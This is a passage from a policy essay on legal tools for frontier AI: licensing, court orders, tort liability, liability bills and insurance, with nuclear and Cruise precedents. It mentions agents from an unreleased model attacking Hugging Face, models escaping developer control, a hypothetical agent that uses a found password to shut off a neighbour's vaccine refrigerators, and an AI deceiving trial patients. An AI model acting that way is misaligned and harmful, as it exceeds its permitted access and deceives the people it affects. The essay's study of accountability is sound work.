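| How fast | The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond, less in an emergency | Under ordinary federal rules, a temporary order can come within days |
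| Appeal | EU courts; the restriction stands unless a judge suspends it | Under ordinary federal rules, a higher court |

Under Anthropic's draft, the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage or deaths on the scale of the thresholds. An order would still be possible, because the test is about future harm, and an escape that did little harm could be evidence of worse to come. But the government would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable and near, probably with evidence that the developer holds. The draft would help by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

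The Commission has a much easier standard to meet, but its power is to restrict a model's availability on the market or withdraw it from the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came largely from an unreleased model, so withdrawing that model from the market would have had no effect. A court order about testing would have been more useful for July's events than the EU's apparently stronger power. Anthropic's draft covers a model's "release or use", which could include internal use if the final text says so clearly.

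Prior approval moves the burden of proof from the government to the developer. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that would also allow prison sentences for violators, takes this approach. Suppose the tests on a new model are inconclusive, and an expert sees a 30% chance that it is dangerous. The model would probably stay in use if the government had to prove the danger to a judge, but it could not be released yet if the developer had to prove safety first. Nobody can yet test AI models very reliably, so inconclusive results will be common, and the burden of proof may decide most cases. A slow decision also exposes the public to risk when the government has to prove danger, whereas under prior approval it costs the developer money.

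RAISE Act 2.0, the New York proposal, includes limits on computing power. These limits leave less room for dispute because an official can check how much computing a training run used without judging whether the model is dangerous. They can also apply before release. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, and a fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. If developers need only a third as much computing each year to get the same result, a model that needs 10^26 operations this year will need about 10^25 in two years. Someone has to keep lowering the limit, and the companies will contest every reduction.

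### Nuclear plants

Nuclear power shows how licensing lets a regulator stop unsafe operations, and how a regulator can fail to use that power. An American nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can suspend operations immediately if safety requires it. The owner gets a hearing afterwards.

In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, although there had been no accident. The first of its reactors did not restart until 1989, so the owner lost two years of output. The shutdown penalized the owner for a missing precaution, as a fine for skipped tests is meant to do.

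In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected cracks at the top of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the agency let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to limit the owner's costs. Even an agency with full legal power and decades of experience hesitated when the order was expensive and the evidence incomplete. Evidence about an AI model would usually be incomplete too.

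### Cruise's driverless permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day and played a video of the crash, but nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered.

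The DMV got the full video on 13 October and suspended the driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. It let Cruise keep a permit to test with a human safety driver on board. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer keep testing under live human supervision.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. State and federal authorities later imposed penalties totaling about $2.1 million. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the business, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. It cited cost and competition, so the suspension was not the only cause, but the fines were so small by comparison that they probably had little effect on the decision.

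The permit also let the DMV suspend Cruise once it no longer trusted what the company told it. California has no permit to withdraw from OpenAI, so when it finds the company's answers inadequate, it has to sue and wait for a ruling.

### The case against licensing

Critics of licensing point first to delay. US regulators took nearly four years, from 2008 to 2012, to approve the application for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and a frontier model can be out of date in months. A deadline for the regulator would help. Under US merger law, for example, companies can usually complete a large deal after 30 days unless the government asks for more information. But with such a deadline, an understaffed agency would let models through by default, so the regulator would also need enough qualified staff.

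Davis-Besse supports the worry about capture, in which an agency becomes too close to the industry it regulates. Moving the decision to a court, as Anthropic proposes, would only partly protect against this, because the agency would still decide whether to ask for the order, and a captured agency wouldn't ask. Outside evaluators who report to the government, and a duty to publish the reasons for leaving a model in use, seem more promising.

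The most serious objection is that licences protect established companies. Between 1950 and 1974, the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies to start scheduled domestic airlines and granted none. Large AI developers could likewise meet paperwork requirements that would overwhelm a newcomer, and they have the money to lobby over those requirements.

But that board controlled routes and fares, and it could refuse an airline because the market already had enough. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, new airlines still needed a safety certificate from the FAA, and many got one. An AI regulator could likewise license any company that can develop and test its models safely, whether or not the market needs another developer. Exempting small companies would also help. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models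 only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But a company just below those limits may be running the same dangerous tests as one just above them.

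## Civil liability for harm caused by AI

Licences and court orders are meant to prevent harm, and fines go to the state, so a person or business that an AI system has already harmed usually has to sue for damages. Most such claims fall under tort law, which covers wrongful injury to people and their property. Tort law already applies to everyone, so victims can sue without an AI statute or a regulator willing to act. But the threat of a lawsuit deters carelessness only if victims have a realistic chance of winning.

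### The steps of a claim

In the US, the standard claim is for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and harmed them as a result.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that everyone has a general duty to avoid carelessly injuring other people or damaging their property. AI developers therefore have it too. The duty is less certain when a customer misuses a model, because courts disagree about when one party should pay for another's crime. Some have let victims sue manufacturers whose products lacked safeguards against misuse, while others have protected gun makers from similar claims. Courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which is often what hacking causes.

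To prove a breach, the claimant has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Common practice in the industry is evidence of this but doesn't settle it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case over a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. In its modern form, a company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

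B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. For a general-purpose model, nobody has good figures for P, and L depends on what millions of customers do with it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can help, because courts may treat them as evidence of reasonable practice.

Proving causation is harder still. If a developer skipped a test, the victim has to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it. A model may respond differently to the same request the next day, so an expert may be unable to reproduce the failure. One company may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third connected it to a bank account, so it may be unclear which of them caused the harm. A victim whose bank password was stolen may never learn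 that AI was involved.

The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable, which developers' own public warnings make hard to deny.

The last step, proving harm, is simple for a broken leg or a ruined building. But tort law offers little remedy for damage to an election, or for small losses spread over thousands of people.

### One accident under three standards

Suppose a warehouse uses an AI agent from the fictional developer Northlight to reduce its electricity bill. Without being asked, the agent finds a password, enters the control system of a vaccine distributor next door and turns off its refrigerators. The distributor loses vaccines worth $8 million.

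Northlight could have taken two precautions:

- A monitor that blocks agents from systems they have no permission to use would cost $1 million a year. It would cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 30% to 10%, which prevents an average loss of 20% × $8 million = $1.6 million.
- Northlight could also keep the agent away from industrial equipment until the technology improves. This would cost another $500,000 a year in lost profit and cut the chance from 10% to 2%, which prevents an average loss of 8% × $8 million = $640,000.

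Both precautions are worth their cost to society, but the three legal standards don't all encourage both.

Under negligence, Northlight pays if it had no monitor and the distributor can prove that a reasonable company would have had one. If it had one, it probably pays nothing. Northlight therefore buys the monitor but has little reason to keep the agent off industrial equipment, because courts usually ask how carefully someone did something, not whether they should have done it at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk.

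Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on the company's conduct. The defect can be a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. In many US states, a claimant who alleges an unsafe design has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The monitor would be one, so the result here resembles negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability, which is often called strict, as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies between states.

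True strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under this rule, Northlight would pay for the harm no matter how careful it had been. With only the monitor, it would expect to pay 10% × $8 million = $800,000 a year in damages, so spending $500,000 to reduce that by $640,000 would be worthwhile.

| Standard | Who pays if there was no monitor | Who pays if there was a monitor | What it encourages |
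|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Northlight, if the distributor can prove carelessness | The distributor bears the loss | Precautions that a court can identify and would expect |
| Product liability | Northlight, if the missing monitor made the design defective | The distributor bears the loss, unless a still safer design was reasonable | Safer designs and clear warnings |
| Strict liability | Northlight | Northlight | Any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including delay |

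The warehouse may also be liable for negligence if it gave the agent far more access than it needed. If strict liability makes Northlight always pay the full amount, the distributor has less reason to protect its passwords, unless the court reduces damages for careless victims.

### What the chatbot cases have tested

A claimant can use product liability only if the AI system counts as a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that there was little case law on software, and that software usually did not count as a product unless it was part of a physical object. Lawsuits over chatbots have begun to change that.

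Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to an AI character on the company's app, Character.AI. She alleged negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The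 ruling may influence other judges, but it doesn't bind them.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide make similar claims. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from seeking help and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts come from court filings, and no court had ruled on them by the start of 2026. The dispute shows how difficult it can be to establish causation when the person harmed took the final act, even if the company could foresee it.

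At least eight US states have also sued over chatbots. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, mainly under consumer protection law, and Utah's 2025 lawsuit against Snap includes claims about its My AI chatbot. A state can generally win a consumer protection case without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, but families may still have to sue separately to get damages.

A defamation case supports Weil's point about negligence. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that OpenAI had been careless. She rejected the argument that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, because accepting it would amount to strict liability.

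### Europe's new product law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive establishes that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it online. The developer counts as the manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under rules from 1985, so it will be some time before courts decide cases under the new ones.

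A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive makes that proof easier in several ways:

- If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
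- If the case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove that defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often say that they don't fully understand their models. But a developer remains responsible for defects caused by later updates, or by missing security updates, while it controls the product.

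Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A family in Garcia's position could use it, but the vaccine distributor, as a business, would have to rely on national negligence law.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims of that kind. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the different laws of the EU's 27 member states.

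### Treating frontier AI like dynamite

Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. His main argument is that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer can follow every known best practice, which is all negligence law would require, and still release something dangerous. Strict liability, which applies to abnormally dangerous activities, would give the developer, which knows its models best, a reason to look for better precautions or to wait. Weil adds that this would slow development only where the expected harm approaches the benefits, and that society should want caution in those cases.

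A developer that is liable for all the harm its AI causes may hold back models that are worth releasing, because it earns only part of the benefit. Many benefits of AI, such as a new scientific discovery, go to people who never pay the developer.

Courts may not adopt Weil's proposal on their own. van der Merwe and colleagues note that they rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and that they usually stop applying this kind of liability once the dangerous object has been sold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would settle the matter by statute. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a model for state legislatures. Its main clauses work as follows:

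1. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run and that develop or control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm.
2. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. A developer is liable for such harm however careful it was. It can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.
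4. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim can recover the full amount from any of them. That developer can then seek contributions from the others.
5. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release.
6. Deployers, resellers, cloud providers, users and universities are exempt from the Act if they are independent of the frontier developer. Other laws still apply to them.
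7. Victims can sue, alone or as a group. The state's attorney general can seek injunctions and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap where critical infrastructure is involved.
8. Contracts can't force victims into arbitration or make customers cover the developer's liability. Victims have six years to sue after they discover the injury, or should have discovered it.

The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. Under the bill, they wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

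The thresholds would also exclude the vaccine accident and most of the harm that AI has done so far. However, deaths within twelve months count together, even if they involve different models from the same developer. A hundred separate deaths linked to one company's chatbots could therefore make the company strictly liable. The families of the first victims might not know for months whether the threshold would be reached.

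An Illinois bill uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that critical harms include 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. The publication requirements are light for so much protection, since the bill would shield even a negligent developer.

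### Making AI a product in American law

The most developed federal proposal relies on product liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025. A claimant could win by proving any of four things:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care in the system's design.
- It failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
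- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. In this case the developer is liable even if it took all possible care.

Each failure must also have caused the harm, which can include financial loss and emotional distress. In design cases, the claimant must generally prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The definition of design includes training, testing and unexpected behaviour in the system, so a developer could not easily argue that a surprising ability was not part of the design. Breaking a safety law would make the system defective with respect to the risks the law addresses, but obeying it would not guarantee protection from liability.

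The fourth route would not fit the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the unreleased model used in it. A claim about careless design might fit, because the Act also covers systems that developers build for their own use.

The Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. The National Law Review warns that this raises concerns about due process and fairness. In June 2026, the tracking service BillTrack50 showed no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day.

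The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion to its strict liability bill, would do more about evidence. It would direct courts to consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, whether security was adequate and how independent the testing was. Developers would have to keep their test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce relevant records, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer. This would give developers a reason to keep records that might embarrass them, which an ordinary negligence claim does not always do.

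Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws.

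### A shield for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes replacing part of this liability with certification. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies and be audited by it every year. In exchange, certified developers would be protected from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

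The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers. If a certifier behaved negligently, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection, including the careful ones. This is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, but it might also make the commission reluctant to act, because one revocation could expose much of the industry to liability at once.

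Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks developers of general-purpose AI should have similar protection. Liability depends on which harms a company could foresee, and he doubts that any misuse of AI would count as unforeseeable, because intelligence contributes to everything people do. He also cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid in tort cases, compared with 85% in the US compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

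### Where the proposals disagree

Weil and Ball both doubt that courts can set good standards of care for AI development. Weil would make developers pay for harm whether or not they were careful, and Ball would leave the standards to expert certifiers. Ball fears that one bad ruling by a judge or jury without expertise could set back the whole American AI industry. But courts already use expert witnesses to judge aircraft design and medical treatment. The courts' slowness seems a bigger problem than their lack of expertise. Most cases settle, as Garcia's did, and a ruling can take years, while AI methods change in months. Neither proposal avoids the courts entirely, because Weil's strict liability still requires proof of causation and Ball's scheme still needs someone to decide what was grossly negligent.

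The dispute over misuse is about who can prevent it. Ball's telephone comparison is weak here because a phone company doesn't help write the fraudster's script. An AI developer can train its model to refuse requests, and can itself watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if security was inadequate. But it makes more sense to hold developers responsible for failing to block help with biological weapons, which few customers legitimately need, than for every dishonest email, since phishing emails can look like ordinary marketing.

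Liability for escapes is much less disputed. Ball writes that OpenAI "could and likely should" face liability if a model broke out of a test and defrauded people. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar case, in which a computer worm created during testing escaped and damaged machines worldwide, and thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. Ball's shield would therefore not have protected OpenAI from claims over the Hugging Face attack.

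Strict rules could burden developers of open models most. Ball argues that even a negligence standard would amount to strict liability for them, because a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can always add safeguards that an open developer can't. The developer of a free model also can't raise its price to cover the risk. The Future of Life Institute's five-year limit reduces that burden but doesn't remove it, and some developers would probably stop publishing their most capable models. That would be a real loss if the models are fairly safe, but sensible if they could help someone cause mass casualties. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software only when it is supplied outside commercial activity.

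The Institute's strict liability bill exempts most small firms, but the AI LEAD Act has no size threshold, and its definition of AI covers a great deal of ordinary software. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the Act could make the deployer pay instead. A small clinic that used a model from a bankrupt foreign company might then owe the full damages for a defect it had no way to find, but otherwise the injured patient would have nobody to sue.

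## Insurance, liability caps and damage too large to pay

A court can order a developer to pay for all the damage its model causes, but nobody can collect more than the developer has. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay in full "judgment-proof". When a developer is judgment-proof, some victims go without compensation, and the developer has less reason to be careful.

### Why care stops at a company's worth

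*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a company that could cause more harm than it is worth. In an accident, the company can lose only what it is worth, so it takes only as much care as it would if the harm equaled that amount.

Suppose Northlight, the invented developer, is worth $50 billion and has a 2 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. A safety programme costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an average of 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million of harm a year, so it is worth its cost to society. But Northlight can lose no more than the $50 billion it is worth, so the programme would save it an average of only 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year, and it would not fund the programme. It would make the same choice if the catastrophe were ten times as large.

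Negligence works better than strict liability here, because a careful company escapes liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. For a richer developer, worth $150 billion, the programme saves $150 million a year under strict liability, which is too little to justify running it. Under negligence, if courts expect the programme, running it removes the whole expected loss of 0.002 × $150 billion = $300 million a year, which is enough. This counts against strict liability for the largest AI disasters, although its supporters can answer that courts wouldn't know which programme to expect.

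It is unclear how many AI companies are in Northlight's position. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI might or might not. He concluded that the race between companies and the overconfidence of their founders distort decisions more than a lack of assets does. He based this partly on intuition, as he doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

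OpenAI has since grown much larger, with investors valuing it at $300 billion in March 2025 and, according to Reuters, at $852 billion a year later. But that valuation isn't cash, and much of it could vanish after a disaster caused by OpenAI's own model. The $20 billion limit applies only to insurance, so the harm could be greater. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, yet the institute describes such harm as too large for any insurer to absorb and doesn't explain in its summary who would pay the rest.

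Weil claims in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. In the worst cases nobody would pay anything, because, as he points out, nobody could sue over human extinction, and a smaller disaster might still leave no working courts. Experts disagree widely about the risk of such catastrophes, but if Weil is even partly right, ordinary damages leave out much of the expected harm.

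### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's solution is to charge for the catastrophe before it happens, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. Courts would award them when an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a larger danger. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives people into joining, and some of them fall ill. A system with the same tendency that was more capable, or more willing to wait, might have done something much worse.

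He gives the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, judged by what the company knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm that the company could expect the system to do.
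- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the injuries would halve the risk. EA is the average of this figure across all the compensable harm.

Suppose that deploying the system creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe, so N is $200 million. The company can also expect $20 million of compensable harm, half from deceiving patients and half from ordinary dosing errors. Precautions against deception would do a lot to reduce the catastrophic risk (EP is 0.9), and precautions against dosing errors would do little (0.1), so the average is 0.5. Two patients each suffer $1 million of harm:

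- The deceived patient gets $200 million × 1/20 × 0.9/0.5 = $18 million.
- The patient with the wrong dose gets $200 million × 1/20 × 0.1/0.5 = $2 million.

If ten patients of each kind sue, the punitive damages come to $200 million, which equals N.

The weighting matters because companies might prevent the injuries that warn of a larger danger without reducing the danger itself. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. Under the formula, a company that prevents only the dosing errors still faces the same total in punitive damages. But a company that eliminates every compensable injury pays nothing, even if its system is as dangerous as before.

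The scheme also works only if near misses are common. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, each award has to cover only a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost, so a company that can pay $20 billion per award can be made to cover a $20 trillion disaster. If there are only ten, the same company can cover at most $200 billion and is judgment-proof for anything larger. Insurance wouldn't help in California, where a company can't insure itself against punitive damages.

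American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. A legislature could change that, but the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution rarely permits a punitive award of ten or more times the compensation, and the deceived patient's award is 18 times. Estimating N is also a problem. Weil hopes that tests of AI models will supply the estimate, but a jury that believed the chance of catastrophe was 1 in a million would start from $2 million instead of $200 million, and no existing test could show which figure is right.

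### Compulsory insurance, minimum capital and the state

The companies that most need liability insurance have the least reason to buy it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If this person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would insure the $70,000 they don't have and so could never be made to pay.

A law can require people to carry liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected loss is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so the person has to take more of the risk into account when deciding whether to go ahead. Insurance also encourages care if the insurer can observe precautions and lower the premium for them. If it can't,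 insurance tends to make people less careful, because someone else pays for the harm. A nuclear operator might buy the safety equipment its insurer can see but spend less on staff training, which is harder to observe.

Even insurance that works well wouldn't make the safety programme worth its cost to Northlight. Suppose Northlight had to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion, and its insurer could see whether it ran the programme. The programme would then save it 0.001 × $70 billion = $70 million a year, still far less than the $200 million cost.

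Another remedy is to require developers to hold minimum assets. Shavell finds that this can work better than insurance when insurers can't observe care, because the company's own money stays at risk. But Northlight would need $200 billion in assets before the programme paid for itself under strict liability. Few developers have that much, and a minimum that high would shut out companies that could easily pay for the average harm they cause. A large group could also move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company liable.

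The state can pay for damage beyond anyone's private means. If it does so for free, companies have no reason to be careful, and those that expect a bailout may take more risks. Trout suggests that the government could charge companies a fee based on their risk. The state would cover the $450 billion that Northlight couldn't pay. A fair annual fee would be $900 million without the safety programme and $450 million with it, so Northlight would run the programme.

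In theory, this fee solves the problem without waiting for a disaster or a lawsuit. But an official would have to estimate the risk, and a company that persuaded the official it was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 would save 90% of its fee. Governments also tend to charge too little. The US flood insurance programme undercharged many homeowners for decades, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt.

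### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can charge careful clients less, require precautions in the policy, inspect clients and refuse to cover those who won't comply. It can also leave the client to pay part of each loss, so the client still has a reason to be careful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers helped to found in 1894 because electricity was causing new kinds of fire. Its mark on equipment became a test of whether a building was insurable, and lawmakers later wrote it into law.

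Insurers don't always do this well. Trout cites cases in which they charged too little in order to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Insurers can regulate effectively only under several conditions, and AI makes all of them harder to meet.

Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. They want insurers to rely instead on tests, including attempts to break a system, that show how badly it can fail, as crash tests do for cars. This seems workable for a chatbot that promises refunds it shouldn't, but it is much harder for a catastrophe that nobody has seen.

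An insurer also needs clients whose losses don't all come at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to a faulty AI agent. If the failures are independent, about ten businesses claim in a typical year, and the insurer almost never pays more than $250 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a single $10 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the business market for such models. They therefore recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. This exclusion protects insurers but removes their influence over the failures that developers are best placed to prevent.

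An insurer can influence a client by refusing cover only if the client needs the cover and can't get it from a more lenient insurer. Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. They couldn't use their own insurance subsidiaries, known as captives. Because the rival developers in a mutual would pay for one another's disasters, they would have a strong reason to monitor one another. But the mutual could in effect decide who may develop frontier AI, and an insurer owned by today's leading companies might treat newcomers unfairly.

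### The AI insurance market

Some large insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

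Most of the risk nevertheless remains in "silent" cover, ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Trout and colleagues put the share at over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Silent cover pays some victims but does nothing for safety, because an insurer that never asked about AI can't charge a careless client more. Excluding AI puts the loss back on the company, which may make it more careful if it has the money to pay, but leaves victims with nothing if it doesn't. Catastrophes are mostly uninsured either way, because existing policies, according to Trout, almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

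A few specialists sell cover written for AI, either as an addition to a cyber policy or as a separate policy. The separate policies can cover invented answers, leaked data and copyright claims, and pay up to $50 million, a ten-thousandth of the damage from Northlight's possible catastrophe. One specialist, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties its cover to a standard called AIUC-1, which requires an independent audit and quarterly technical tests. The standard resembles the Underwriters Laboratories mark. The company will lose money on claims if the standard is too weak, but it wins more customers if the standard is easy to meet. Trout works for this company, so he has an interest in the demand for AI insurance, although he says it did not fund his 2025 article.

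Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February in which Weil would propose compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. California set a small precedent by requiring companies that test driverless cars to have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee.

### The Price–Anderson Act

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without insurance, but private insurers could offer only $60 million per plant, and a serious accident could cost far more. Congress responded by passing the Price–Anderson Act in 1957.

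The Act channels the cost of an accident to the plant's operator. The operator's cover pays on behalf of anyone who is legally responsible, including the reactor's designer and the suppliers of its parts. Victims don't have to find out whose valve failed, and each supplier doesn't have to insure against the same disaster. The money comes in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | In 1957 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
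| First | Private insurers, from a policy the operator must buy | $60 million | $500 million per site |
| Second | Every reactor operator in the country, after an accident | None | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Third | The federal government | $500 million | No fixed sum |

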